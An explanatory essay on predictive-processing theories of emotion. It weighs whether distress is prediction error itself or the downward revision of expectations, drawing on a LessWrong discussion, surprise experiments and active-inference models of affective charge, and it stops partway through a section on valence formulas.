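# Prediction error and suffering: is distress the mismatch itself or the revision of expectations that follows?

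## Prediction, error and revision

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind that treat prediction as the brain's main function. They hold that the brain uses a model of the world to predict what the senses will deliver next, registers any difference between the prediction and the input, and then either changes the model or acts on the world to reduce that difference. Researchers first used these theories to explain perception and have since extended them to emotion, which raises the question of where in this sequence a bad feeling belongs.

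Suppose a woman leaves a job interview sure of an offer, then opens an email turning her down. The email isn't what she expected. She revises her expectations for the coming year: she won't move to the new city or earn a larger salary, and she will spend more months in a job she dislikes. Her hopes, which had risen all week, fall. She also doesn't have the job she wanted, which would be true whatever she had predicted. Any of these could be the part that hurts, and in an ordinary disappointment they all happen almost at once.

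*Vipassana Meditation and Active Inference* (Sturgeon, 2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, first describes suffering as the experience of prediction error (the *mismatch view* of distress). It later describes suffering as the result of revising one's model to expect fewer good experiences or more bad ones (the *update view*). A commenter replied that the first description was enough by itself.

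### How a predicting brain works

Perception has to work backwards from sensations to their causes. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, illustrates this with an imaginary animal that must judge the size of a piece of food using a single light receptor. Larger items reflect more light, so brightness is a clue to size, but the receptor is noisy. The animal also knows from experience how common each size is (the prior). This knowledge, together with its knowledge of how bright each size tends to look (the likelihood), makes up its *generative model*, a model of what causes its sensations that it can use to work out what to expect next.

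A *prediction error* is the difference between what the model predicted and what the senses registered. Bogacz's animal has two errors, one between the brightness it registers and the brightness its current guess about size would produce, and one between that guess and the usual size of food. The two errors pull on the guess, which settles where the pulls balance. How hard each one pulls depends on its *precision*, the confidence placed in a signal or a prior belief. Mathematically, precision is one divided by the variance, so a noisy receptor has low precision and its errors barely move the guess. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, compare this weighting to the gain in a Kalman filter, an engineering method for estimating a changing state from noisy readings. They also connect it with attention, which on this account gives some errors more weight and others less.

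Friston and Parr also separate inference from learning. An animal makes an inference about the present when it decides that a berry is small. It learns when it comes to expect smaller berries, which changes its later guesses.

The theory's central quantity is *free energy*. Its definition starts from surprise, which here means how improbable the model made the data: the negative logarithm of their probability. This is a number, and nobody need feel surprised for it to be large. Computing it exactly would mean adding up every possible cause of the data, which is usually out of reach, so the theory works with a substitute. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, write it as a sum:

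free energy = surprise + distance between the current belief about the causes and the correct belief given the data

The distance cannot be negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. If all the uncertainty follows bell curves, free energy reduces to squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision, plus terms that depend only on the variances. Writers therefore use "free energy" and "prediction error" interchangeably, which is usually harmless.

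In *active inference*, an organism can reduce a prediction error by changing its prediction or by changing the world until the prediction comes true. Friston and Parr describe a simulated arm that writes something like joined-up letters. The arm's model includes the expectation that a series of locations will attract its finger in turn. This expectation generates predictions of what the joints should register, and reflex-like forces on the joints cancel the errors by producing the predicted movement. These predictions take the place of the motor commands used in other theories.

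Joffily and Coricelli also explain preferences through expectations. They replace desired states with expected ones, so an animal approaches the states to which its model gives high probability. They add that a rabbit that expected to visit foxes would be less likely to survive, which is why the expectations of living animals tend to be good for them. Older accounts of emotion keep belief and desire apart. Joffily and Coricelli illustrate those accounts with Lucia, who is waiting for a train. If she wants it to be on time and is unsure whether it will be, she feels hope, and she is disappointed once she becomes certain that it will not. If she had not wanted it to be on time, the same discovery would have brought her relief.

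Counting desires as predictions stretches the ordinary meaning of "prediction". A hiker lost in the snow correctly forecasts that she will be cold all night. In the active-inference sense, her body still predicts a temperature of 37 degrees, so a large error persists even though nothing has contradicted her forecast. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (2025) describes how a brain could maintain such a prediction by setting the desired outcome as a prediction and suppressing updates to it, so that only action can close the gap. The claim that distress is prediction error therefore means different things depending on whether the prediction is a forecast, which experience corrects, or a standing preference, which experience may not change.

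Researchers disagree about how literally to take the framework. Friston and Parr hold that one can describe anything with characteristic states, from a process at a synapse to a whole person, as if it were doing predictive coding (the version of the theory in which predictions flow down through the brain's levels and errors flow up). A description that fits a synapse cannot by itself distinguish things that feel from things that don't, so an account of distress in these terms needs a further condition for experience. In psychiatry, *Predictive coding in psychopathology* (2026) discusses whether the framework supplies a mechanism or only a new vocabulary.

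### "Is" and "causes"

*Valence* is how good or bad an experience feels. *Distress* is any feeling with negative valence, however brief, and *suffering* is distress serious or lasting enough to matter to the one who has it. Annoyance at a dropped spoon is only distress, while months of dread before a trial are also suffering. A theory that explains the annoyance may not explain the dread. A momentary prediction error lasts about as long as a flash of annoyance, but it doesn't by itself explain why dread can last for months without any news.

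The claim that distress *is* prediction error also differs from the claim that prediction error *causes* distress. Lightning is an electrical discharge, so it never occurs without one. It also causes forest fires, but many strikes start no fire and many fires start in other ways. One clear case of prediction error without distress, or of distress without prediction error, would refute the first claim. The second is compatible with both cases, since causes can fail to take effect and effects can have other causes. An experiment in which bad feelings reliably follow errors is therefore good evidence for a causal link but much weaker evidence for an identity.

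Authors sometimes mix definitional claims with causal ones. Sturgeon's second description uses causal wording in place of a definition, with suffering "arising from" the revision. Joffily and Coricelli make both kinds of claim but keep them distinct. They define valence as the rate at which free energy falls, so rising free energy is negative valence by definition. They also propose that negative valence raises the *learning rate*, the fraction of each error that goes into revising the model. In their model, then, the feeling affects how much people revise. A finding that people revise most when they feel worst would fit this model as well as it fits the update view, on which the revision is what hurts.

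### The same error, two revisions

Suppose you expect a meal at a restaurant to have a value of 10, on some scale of enjoyment, and it turns out to have a value of 4. The error is 4 − 10 = −6. How far should you lower your expectation of the place? If the uncertainties follow bell curves, the answer is

revision = error × prior variance / (prior variance + observation variance)

The prior variance measures how unsure you were about the restaurant's usual standard, and the observation variance measures how much individual meals vary around it.

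In one version, you have eaten there fifty times and the kitchen is erratic. The prior variance is 1 and the observation variance is 9, so you revise your estimate by only a tenth of the error, to 9.4, and put the meal down to a bad night. In the other version, you are there for the first time, on a friend's recommendation, and the kitchen is known for consistency. The prior variance is 9 and the observation variance is 1, so you revise your estimate by nine tenths of the error, to 4.6. In its simplest form, the mismatch view predicts equal distress in both versions, while the update view predicts far more in the second.

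The surprise is also the same for both restaurants. The two variances add up to 10 in each case, so a meal of 4 had the same probability under both models, and the surprise is 3.87 in natural log units. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) gives a formula that splits surprise into the change in belief and the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The change in belief is 0.18 for the familiar restaurant and 2.32 for the new one, and the remaining uncertainty is 3.69 and 1.55 respectively.

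A defender of the mismatch view could reply that an error should count only after it is weighted by its precision. Dividing −6 by the observation variance gives about −0.67 for the erratic kitchen and −6 for the consistent one. But the two views still differ, because the same weighted error can produce revisions of different sizes. With an observation variance of 1, the weighted error is −6 whether the prior variance is 1 or 9, but the estimate falls to 7 in the first case and to 4.6 in the second.

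A diary of someone's moods can distinguish the two views only if her learning rate changes. In the plain update rule, as *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) states it, the change in an estimate equals the learning rate times the error. If she always revised her estimate by a tenth of the error, her revisions would be exactly proportional to her errors, and both views would rank her bad moments in the same order.

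*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* notes that under most conditions the degree of surprise is tightly linked to the revision it calls for, and experimenters have had to design special tasks to separate them. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and Dolan (2016), in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, designed one that measured how unexpected an observation was separately from the shift in belief it produced. The brain data from such tasks are mixed. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked revision in two of the studies that the EEG paper reviews and surprise in another.

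The mathematics is clearer. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 formal definitions of surprise. They begin with someone who opens the curtains on a snowy street after a forecast of sun, and ask whether she is surprised because her expectation was wrong or because she must now trust the forecast less. They prove that one cannot calculate the change in belief from the improbability of the observation alone, as the restaurant example illustrates.

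### Errors with and without a sign

The minus sign in −6 comes from the subtraction and does not mean that the outcome was bad. The same −6 would be welcome if the 10 and the 4 were minutes of waiting for a table, and neither good nor bad if they were degrees of tilt in a picture on the wall. Den Ouden, Kok and de Lange (2012) make the general point in *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* that perceptual outcomes can be more or less surprising, but not better or worse than expected. Sensory areas of the brain respond to mismatch of any kind. They respond more strongly to a repeated tone when the listener expected the pitch to rise, and they respond when an expected stimulus fails to appear.

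A *reward prediction error* indicates whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, because it is the reward received minus the reward expected. Den Ouden and colleagues review recordings from macaques of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small midbrain region. In these recordings, the neurons fire faster when an outcome is better than expected, keep their usual rate when it matches expectation, and stop firing when an expected reward does not come. Neurons in the lateral habenula, another brain region, show the opposite pattern and fire more after an unexpected punishment.

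The shared name "prediction error" has caused confusion. Friston and Parr call it "a little unfortunate" because it suggests that dopamine signals a prediction error in predictive coding's sense. They interpret dopamine as reflecting precision, in particular confidence in the current course of action. This confidence often rises after an unexpected reward, so the dopamine response looks like a reward prediction error.

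In tasks that unfold over several steps a reward prediction error also takes in the future. Modirshanechi and colleagues give its size as the absolute value of

r + λV(s′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s′) is the value of the new situation, λ is a discount on the future, and Q(s, a) is what the agent expected from taking that action in the old situation. Without the absolute value, the expression keeps its sign. The woman with the rejection email receives almost nothing, good or bad, in the moment of reading it; nearly all of her negative error comes from the fall in V. That fall is already a change in how good the future looks, whether or not it leaves a lasting mark on her model. So if mood follows reward prediction errors, a defender of the update view can claim the result as easily as a defender of the mismatch view.

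Studies of feeling reach different results depending on which error they measure. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that successful prediction goes with positive feeling in perception tasks, whereas in gambling tasks happiness rises after positive reward prediction errors and falls after negative ones. An unexpected win is a large error, yet it makes the winner happier. The gambling results therefore connect distress with doing worse than expected and do not support the idea that mismatch itself is unpleasant. Evidence for that idea has to come from errors in which nothing of value is at stake.

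## The view that distress is the mismatch itself

The commenter who preferred Sturgeon's first description of suffering gave a musical example. A performer plays a sour note, and the listener feels distress at once because the sound clashes with what she predicted. The clash is unpleasant even if she doesn't conclude that the rest of the concert will be bad or decide to avoid the orchestra in future. On this view, every prediction error contains some suffering, and any revision of expectations that follows is separate from that suffering.

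The example is well chosen because the update view places distress in the lowering of expectations, and the listener's expectations about later concerts hardly change. If the performer is a famous violinist, she already knew that famous violinists occasionally slip, so she learns very little from one bad note. A defender of the update view could answer that she lowers her expectations for the next few bars, but she would also wince at a sour final note, which has no bars after it.

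Another case in Sturgeon's own post supports the mismatch view. A man living in slavery believes that he should live in freedom, and what he observes contradicts that belief every day. He learned long ago what his situation is, so he has little left to revise. If distress consisted only of revision, his should have faded once he understood that he was a slave, but he still suffers, and his belief still conflicts with what he observes.

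The view also applies to creatures with little idea of a future. A newborn probably doesn't represent next week, but her brain can still register that something differs from what it predicted. The view gives a simple account of why some distress is more intense, too. If attention gives an error more weight, listening for a dripping tap should make the drip more annoying, and it does.

### Lottery wins and warm showers

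Good surprises, such as Sturgeon's example of a lottery win, are the obvious difficulty for this view. The commenter replied that even a win contains a faint discomfort, which is hard to detect beside the joy, and that the happiness comes from the news. On this account, a microwave's high-pitched beep works the same way. The noise is irritating, but it signals that the food is ready, and that good news usually outweighs the irritation.

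Another reader of the post objected that a warm shower can be just as unexpected as a cold one, yet most people feel no discomfort when they step into it. An ordinary walk also produces constant prediction errors, as leaves move and strangers turn corners, and most people feel neutral about nearly all of them.

The commenter held that the warm shower causes less error because it shocks the body less. The remaining discomfort is very slight, like watching a video at a slightly lower resolution, and a person would notice it if nothing else held her attention. A walk also relieves the boredom and restlessness of sitting at home, and that relief hides the small irritations along the way.

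The remark about shock to the body changes what the error is measured against. If a bather expects water at 30 degrees, water at 38 degrees and water at 22 degrees both differ from her forecast by 8 degrees. The cold water produces the larger error only if we compare both with something else, such as the body's preferred temperature of about 37 degrees, from which the cold water differs by 15 degrees and the warm water by 1. This replaces the forecast with a standing preference. The commenter made the same substitution explicitly later in the discussion, suggesting that people always generate error from the gap between their ideal world and the one they observe. On that view, a child's wonderful day at Disney World narrows the gap, however unexpected it is.

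If mismatch is measured against ideals, the mismatch view can easily explain the shower and lottery cases. But it then amounts to the claim that people feel bad when the world falls short of what they want, which people believed long before anyone modelled the brain as a predicting machine. The sour note doesn't support anything new either, since the listener wanted the music to be in tune. The view is distinctive only if it is about errors in forecasts, and the warm shower is a counterexample to that version unless the hidden discomfort is real.

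### Testing for a hidden discomfort

A discomfort that nobody could ever notice would be a poor candidate for distress, which is a feeling by definition. The commenter's claim is better than that, because it specifies when people would notice: when their attention is free. It also has consequences for how feelings should vary. Let δ be the amount by which an outcome is better than expected (negative if it is worse), and suppose that

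feeling = a × δ − c × |δ|

where a is the strength of the ordinary reaction to good or bad news and c is a small cost of having been wrong. If a is 1 and c is 0.1, an outcome 10 points better than expected produces a feeling of +9, and an outcome 10 points worse produces −11. The hidden discomfort would therefore appear as an asymmetry, with bad surprises hurting more than equally large good surprises please. Unfortunately, the asymmetry would not identify its cause. Psychologists and economists already have another explanation for patterns like this, loss aversion, on which people simply weigh losses more heavily than gains.

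A better test would keep the news the same and add a mismatch unrelated to it. Everyone in the experiment would have the same chance of winning the same prize. Half would hear the result in the voice that had announced every earlier result, and half in a voice they had never heard. If mismatch is unpleasant in itself, the people who heard the new voice should be slightly less happy in the first moments after hearing the result.

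Researchers already have a method for producing mismatches that are neither good nor bad for the participant, which gambling experiments cannot do. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) describes this method, the repetition-change paradigm, in which experimenters repeat a stimulus until people expect it and then change it without warning. A change in colour surprises most participants, as does a change from a male to a female voice. Announcing a change and then not making it also causes surprise.

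### Frowning at trivia

Topolinski and Strack (2015), in *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise*, tested neutral surprises by recording facial muscle activity in 28 volunteers as they read trivia. Half of the 44 statements were surprising, such as one attributing the invention of matches to Johnny Walker, and half were not, such as one about women living longer than men. A separate group of 12 people rated the surprising statements 7.0 on average and the others 2.1, on a ten-point scale of surprise. The experimenters told the volunteers that the electrodes on their faces measured skin conductance and that the trivia were entertainment during a break. Each statement stayed on the screen for six seconds and required no response.

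The electrodes covered three muscles. The corrugator draws the eyebrows together in a frown, the zygomaticus raises the corners of the mouth in a smile, and the frontalis raises the eyebrows. The corrugator was about half a standard deviation more active for surprising statements than for unsurprising ones (d = 0.48, p = .014). The other two muscles showed no reliable difference, although Topolinski and Strack had predicted that surprise would reduce smiling.

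If the frown expressed displeasure, it supports the mismatch view. Learning who invented matches doesn't make anyone's future worse, so the update view can't explain the displeasure. But the readers did revise a belief about matches, so the experiment cannot distinguish an unpleasant error from an unpleasant effort to absorb the correction.

The frown may also not have shown displeasure, because people frown when they concentrate. Topolinski and Strack answer that mental effort usually activates the eyebrow-raising muscle about as much as the frowning muscle, and the eyebrow-raising muscle didn't respond. But with only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a response. The test of whether surprise affected the three muscles differently fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = .060). Topolinski and Strack call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that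 some statements may have caused confusion or annoyance.

They averaged muscle activity over the whole six seconds, so the word "immediate" in their title depends on an argument about timing. They estimate that reading a statement takes one or two seconds and that checking it against memory takes one or two more. Because the face also needs time to respond to such thoughts, they think later puzzling is unlikely to have affected the data. But their own estimates leave at least two seconds over.

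Topolinski and Strack describe the state as subtle, brief and not necessarily conscious, and they don't claim to have found much suffering. In their view, whether people end up feeling good or bad about an event depends on the event itself. To the extent that the state is unconscious, it isn't distress. The commenter's view requires a state that people could feel if they attended to it, but the experimenters didn't ask their volunteers how they felt, to avoid prompting them.

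### Before the surprise makes sense

Asking people how they felt would have raised another problem, because they usually answer after they have worked out what happened. Noordewier (2016) builds a theory on this delay in *The dynamics of surprise and curiosity*, a chapter she later revised and published with Topolinski and Eric van Dijk. When a rabbit hops into an office, people first stop what they are doing, unsure what to make of it. Once they understand that there is a rabbit in the office, they are amused or annoyed. Noordewier uses "surprise" only for the interruption and argues that it is mildly unpleasant whatever the event turns out to be, because people need a world they can predict and make sense of. She argues that studies in which people call surprise pleasant have mostly measured how they felt about the gift or the profit once they had understood it.

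This theory would explain why nobody complains about a lottery win. The discomfort would be over within seconds, before the winner had any reason to report on her feelings. Noordewier collects several findings in its favour:

- Noordewier and Breugelmans (2013) took screenshots, one second apart, of people receiving good surprises on television. Other people judged that the faces looked relatively negative at first and more positive later.
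- In a 2006 experiment led by Rainer Reisenzein, participants who were judging photographs of faces suddenly saw their own. The frowning muscle tightened slightly, and the smiling muscle followed one to three seconds later.
- Mendes and colleagues (2007) had participants talk with someone who did or didn't fit a stereotype, such as a Latino partner of high or low social status. Participants preferred the partners who fitted, and those who didn't fit set off a pattern of heart and blood-vessel activity associated with threat.
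- Less than a tenth of a second after an outcome conflicts with what a person expected, EEG recordings show a dip in voltage, the error-related negativity. Other researchers have linked it to defensive reactions.

All of these have other explanations. A startled person can look unhappy to a stranger without being unhappy, and people dislike unflattering photographs of themselves for reasons unrelated to prediction. Someone talking with a person who defies a stereotype is unsure how to behave throughout the conversation. The error-related negativity is named for the mistakes people make in laboratory tasks, and those mistakes are failures as well as mismatches. By contrast, a later brain response, the P300, is generally about the same size for good, bad and neutral events. It peaks between a quarter and half a second after an unexpected event and is larger when the event is less probable.

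Bodily measures have a similar weakness. Noordewier, Scheepers and colleagues (2021), in *On the physiology of interruption after unexpectedness*, compared surprise with the freezing that follows a threat, because both involve stopping and paying attention in order to act effectively. If that explains the resemblance, a bodily change common to surprise and threat may reflect only stopping and attending, and would not show that surprise feels bad.

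Researchers later looked for the early frown with webcams and mostly failed to find it. In one experiment, 52 people watched a series of pictures of buildings until a moving image of a puppy appeared. They rated the puppy as surprising and pleasant. Software that scores expressions found no reliable change for the first six seconds and then a shift towards the positive. Nine people lowered their eyebrows, but on average almost five seconds after the puppy appeared, which is late for an immediate reaction. In another experiment, 112 people saw a series of neutral faces followed either by a woman in a pig-nose mask or by a man with wounds on his face. The two groups' expressions were alike for the first two seconds and then diverged. One person lowered their eyebrows at the pig nose, and 14 at the wounds.

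Pleasure at a good surprise took time to show, as Noordewier's theory predicts, but these results don't support the theory's claim that surprise is unpleasant at first. The trivia result may still be correct, because electrodes can detect tension too slight for a camera to pick up, but any tension they recorded must have been small.

Reisenzein and colleagues interpret the feeling of surprise differently. In their model, an unconscious mechanism continuously compares what people believe with what they perceive and produces a signal when the two conflict. Surprise is the awareness of that signal, and it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. After reviewing the evidence, they conclude that a failed prediction sometimes evokes a negative feeling, but that nobody has shown convincingly that it always does. Even if it always did, they add, the feeling could be an effect of surprise instead of a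 part of it. The mismatch view likewise has to show that distress is the prediction error itself and not an effect of it.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Reisenzein and colleagues treat people's reports as the most sensitive indicator of surprise available, whereas Noordewier thinks most reports come too late to capture it. There is little sign of a hidden discomfort in the reports and only a few signs in measurements of faces and muscles, which cannot easily distinguish displeasure from concentration.

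Other evidence comes from what people do after something violates their expectations. In *Understanding all inconsistency compensation as a palliative response to violated expectations*, Proulx, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones (2012) propose that such violations produce aversive arousal, an unpleasant state of alertness, and that people act to relieve it, for instance by reaffirming their existing beliefs. This would bring much of the research on inconsistency under one mechanism. A state that people act to relieve also seems closer to real discomfort than the brow twitch in the trivia experiment. But much of the research on inconsistency concerns things that people care about, such as their self-image or sense of control, and in those cases the arousal could come from the threat to what they value.

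### The dark room

A creature that disliked prediction error above everything else should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because it could perfectly predict that nothing would happen. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that a mind whose core aim was to minimise prediction error could cheat in this way, and they treat the problem as a warning against trying to explain all of psychology with one principle.

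Sun and Firestone direct the argument at theories of behavior, but it applies just as well to a theory of feeling. People find solitary confinement dreadful, and many find even a single uneventful afternoon hard to bear. If distress were the mismatch itself, nobody would be more comfortable than a person in a room where nothing unexpected ever happens.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied the same year in *Controlled Optimism*. They argue that living things come with optimistic expectations of being fed, warm and successful in the kind of life that suits them, and act to make these expectations come true. A dark room without food contradicts these expectations more with every hour. In active inference, agents also choose actions partly for the information they will gain, so an unexplored building can attract them more than a room they already know.

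This is a reasonable defence of active inference, and it explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it helps the mismatch view of distress much less. A prisoner who has spent a year alone in a dark cell no longer forecasts light or company, and his forecasts are almost always right. His situation involves a large error only if his desire for light and company counts as a prediction. As with the shower, the mismatch view gives the right answer by measuring the error against what the person wants.

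One could also say that the prisoner's brain predicts variety, so monotony is itself an error. But then both novelty and its absence would count as errors, and the view could explain any distress by assuming a suitable expectation. Its defenders therefore need a way to find out what a person's standing predictions are before seeing what distresses her.

### Errors that people seek out

People seek out unexpected events. Infants look longer at events that seem impossible. In Reisenzein and colleagues' model, the feeling of surprise makes people curious about what happened and why, which motivates them to investigate. Adults pay to see magicians, and audiences have enjoyed the sudden loud chord in the quiet slow movement of Haydn's *Surprise Symphony* for more than two centuries.

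Babies love peek-a-boo, a game made of small violations of expectation. A face that suddenly pops up from behind the sofa delights a baby if it is her father's but may frighten her if it is a stranger's. The difference is whether she feels safe, which is separate from the size of the prediction error.

Noordewier attributes pleasures like these to what follows the mismatch. She argues that getting a joke is rewarding even if the moment of confusion before it was not. A defender of the mismatch view can explain the pleasures of music and magic in the same way, and some theorists go further and say that the pleasure is the fall in prediction error itself.

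The reader of a detective novel is a harder case for this view, because she would be annoyed to learn the murderer's name on the first page. She seems to want the puzzlement as well as the solution. One possible answer is that puzzlement is mildly unpleasant but worth having, like the hunger people deliberately bring to a feast so that the food will taste better. This answer makes hidden discomfort consistent with curiosity and play, but it gives no reason to believe the discomfort exists, since the reader would behave the same way if she enjoyed being puzzled.

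### A weak claim and a strong claim

The commenter's position includes a weak claim, that every mismatch is somewhat unpleasant, and a strong claim, that suffering is nothing more than mismatch. The evidence leaves the weak claim open. Some neutral surprises may be slightly unpleasant for a second or two, and a clash such as the sour note can grate before anyone has drawn a conclusion from it, but nobody has shown that every mismatch is unpleasant. The voice experiment could test this if the researchers measured feelings quickly and could separate displeasure from concentration.

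The strong claim fails in a simpler case. If the woman waiting to hear about the job had thought her chances were exactly even, an acceptance email and a rejection email would be equally surprising, at 0.69 in natural log units. Each would move her from even odds to certainty, and she would be equally confident in both messages, so weighting the errors by precision would not distinguish them. In the formula above, the strong claim sets a to zero, which leaves only the term for having been wrong, and that term is the same for both emails. The claim therefore implies that she would feel equally bad whether she got the job or was rejected.

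The commenter can reply that the acceptance email also causes discomfort, but that joy masks it. The joy then has to come from something other than mismatch, such as what the email means for her life. The rejection email also means something for her life, and that could be why it distresses her.

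## The view that distress is the worsening of expectations

If someone thinks she has an even chance of getting a job, an acceptance and a rejection surprise her equally but move her expectations in opposite directions. Suppose the coming year would be worth 10 to her with the job and 4 without it. At even odds she expects a year worth 7, so the acceptance raises her outlook by 3 and the rejection lowers it by 3. On the update view, the lowering distresses her. The view can therefore explain why only the rejection feels bad without assuming that the acceptance also causes discomfort, which joy from another source covers up.

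On this view, distress also depends on how much is at stake. If the odds stay even but the job matters twice as much to her, a rejection lowers her outlook by 6 and should hurt more, even though it is no more surprising.

### Fewer good experiences, or more bad ones

Sturgeon defines suffering as the state that arises when people revise their model of the world to include "fewer positive experiences in future or more negative experiences". Joy arises from the opposite revision, towards more good experiences or fewer bad ones. This definition of joy includes relief, such as when a patient learns that she doesn't need an operation after all and so expects one less bad experience.

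Sturgeon applies the definition to hard exercise and extreme sports, in which people feel pain without minding it much because they expect to be better off later. A runner's legs burn on the last hill, but she knew they would, and the burning doesn't make her less hopeful about the race she is training for. If her legs burned the same way while she sat at her desk, she would wonder what was wrong with her, and her future would look worse to her.

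Sturgeon also connects the definition with mood, which on this account reflects whether a person is getting more or less of what they want. When hopes repeatedly fail, mood drops, which signals that the person should try a different approach.

In a discussion of warm and cold showers in the comments on the post, Sturgeon wrote that an error causes suffering when it strongly indicates that one's preferences will be harder to satisfy, and feels good when it indicates that they will be easier to satisfy. Someone trying a sandwich shop for the first time is pleased if the food is much better than she expected, and if this keeps happening she may feel that she has found a good way of doing things. On this version of the view, a blast of cold water is distressing because it means an unpleasant few minutes or a broken boiler, while unexpected warmth suggests no such problem.

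### Beliefs about what one will do

*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents the closest formal counterpart to this view within active inference. Its model concerns an agent's beliefs about its own *policies*, or plans of action. Active inference treats a plan as a hypothesis about what the agent will do, so new observations can be evidence for or against it.

The agent scores each plan by its *expected free energy*, G, and lower scores are better. Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, write the score as

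G = − expected information gain − expected utility

where the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it. A plan scores well if it should lead to preferred outcomes or teach the agent something.

Suppose a hiker can return to her car over a bridge, which has a G of 1, or by a long path round a lake, which has a G of 3. She initially gives the bridge a probability of 0.8 and the lake path 0.2, so π = (0.8, 0.2). She then meets walkers coming back from the bridge and shaking their heads. If this is six times as probable when she will end up on the lake path as when she will cross the bridge, her odds in favour of the bridge change from 4:1 to 4:6, and her new beliefs are π̄ = (0.4, 0.6).

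*Unveiling the Aha! moment*, which models sudden insight, gives equations of the same form for these two sets of beliefs. With a precision γ added, they are

π = softmax(−γG) and π̄ = softmax(−γG − F)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. F measures how badly each plan accounts for the new observation, and the precision γ determines how strongly the agent favours plans with low G. In the hiker's case, γ is about 0.69. If it halved, her initial odds on the bridge would fall from 4:1 to 2:1, although the bridge would still have the better score.

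*Affective charge* is the difference that the observation makes to the average score of the plans she expects to follow:

AC = (π − π̄) · G

Before the observation, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Afterwards it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The affective charge is 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8, which is negative, so the hiker's precision falls and she relies less on her scores when she next chooses what to do. An observation that made the bridge more likely would have given a positive charge and raised her precision.

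Hesp and colleagues describe affective charge as a quantity that "lends a sign to otherwise unsigned divergences between predictions and outcomes". The sign comes from G. If the bridge and the lake path had equal scores, the charge would be zero no matter how much the walkers changed the hiker's mind. So she could be surprised and revise her beliefs without feeling better or worse.

The charge can be negative even when an animal is sure what to do. Hesp and colleagues give the example of hunted prey, which can be certain that it must flee and still be in a strongly negative state. Suppose a deer can keep grazing, with a G of 1, or run, with a G of 3, and it starts with the hiker's beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. When it sees a wolf, its beliefs change to 0.01 and 0.99. The average score rises from 1.4 to 2.98, so the charge is −1.58, about twice as bad as the hiker's. The charge is negative even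 though the deer is far surer of its next move, because it is now sure of a plan it had already scored badly.

### From affective charge to a feeling

In the full model, affective charge is evidence for valence rather than valence itself. A higher level of the model uses the sign of the charge to infer whether the agent is in a good or a bad state. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes valence in this model as inferred "in part" from the mismatch between beliefs about policies before and after an observation. This inference then affects the precision with which the agent begins its next task. After several failures, the agent starts out less confident, even if nothing has yet gone wrong in that task. This resembles Sturgeon's account of mood, in which repeated disappointments are a reason to change one's approach.

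Hesp and colleagues tested the model on a simulated agent in a T-maze, which had to learn which arm held the reward. Once it had learned, they reversed the arrangement. Pattisapu and colleagues summarise the result as positive valence going with riskier behaviour, and moving the reward producing negative valence and more cautious exploration. According to Whyte and colleagues, the representation of valence also improved the agent's performance after the reversal. This representation gave the agent a running estimate of how far to trust its model of the consequences of its actions.

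The simulations show that a signal of this kind could be useful, but not that it is what people feel, because Hesp and colleagues labelled the signal "valence" when they built the agent. They claim only face validity for the model and propose fitting it to behaviour and brain responses next. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, which builds on the idea, adds that the neural mechanism that could carry it out remains unclear.

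If the agent's higher level infers valence from affective charge, the revision of expectations is evidence for the feeling, not the feeling itself. The inference could go wrong, as when someone whose prospects are improving concludes from a racing heart that things are going badly. Whyte and colleagues propose a minimal link between active inference and consciousness, in which a creature's experience cannot change unless its beliefs about the world, its body or its brain change. They don't claim the reverse, so on their account beliefs about plans could change without any change in experience, and a negative charge could occur in a creature that feels nothing.

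### Confidence in action and hope for the future

Affective charge, in Hesp and colleagues' model, reflects a change in the agent's confidence in its plans, whereas Sturgeon's definition refers to a change in the agent's forecast of good and bad experiences. The two changes usually occur together, since people whose plans are failing also tend to expect a worse future.

The formula and Sturgeon's definition give different results when bad news affects every plan equally. Suppose the hiker gets a message that her car has been stolen, so she will face a long wait for a lift whichever way she walks. Each plan's G rises by 5, to 6 for the bridge and 8 for the lake path. The message gives her no reason to change routes, so her beliefs about which one she will take stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and her affective charge is zero. She is surely upset. Sturgeon's definition gives the right answer, because her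 evening now contains more bad experiences. The formula would match it only if it compared the old average G with the new one, which gives 1.4 − 6.4 = −5.

This weakness matters because some of the worst news is about things no plan can change. A defender of affective charge could plausibly say that a theft also shakes a person's confidence in her model of the world, or that she begins to consider new plans, such as calling a friend. But her distress seems to come from losing the car, and she would be upset even if she had always known that cars get stolen there and could think of nothing to do.

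G includes information as well as preferred outcomes. If an observation leads an agent to expect to follow a plan with the same expected utility as its old one but more to learn, the agent's affective charge is positive. Under Sturgeon's definition, this would be joy only if learning is itself a good experience or leads to one.

In some later and related models, affect depends more on forecasts. *Sophisticated Affective Inference* (Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) simulates an agent whose affective states depend on how it expects possible outcomes to change its later beliefs. The agent goes over a situation repeatedly until its simulations include unlikely but frightening outcomes, and certain settings of the model produce something like anxiety. This is a good case for the update view, because a person lying awake at night can talk herself into a worse outlook and feel dreadful even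 though nothing around her has contradicted her predictions.

Pattisapu and colleagues chose a simpler formula, which compares the present outcome with what the agent expected:

valence = utility − expected utility

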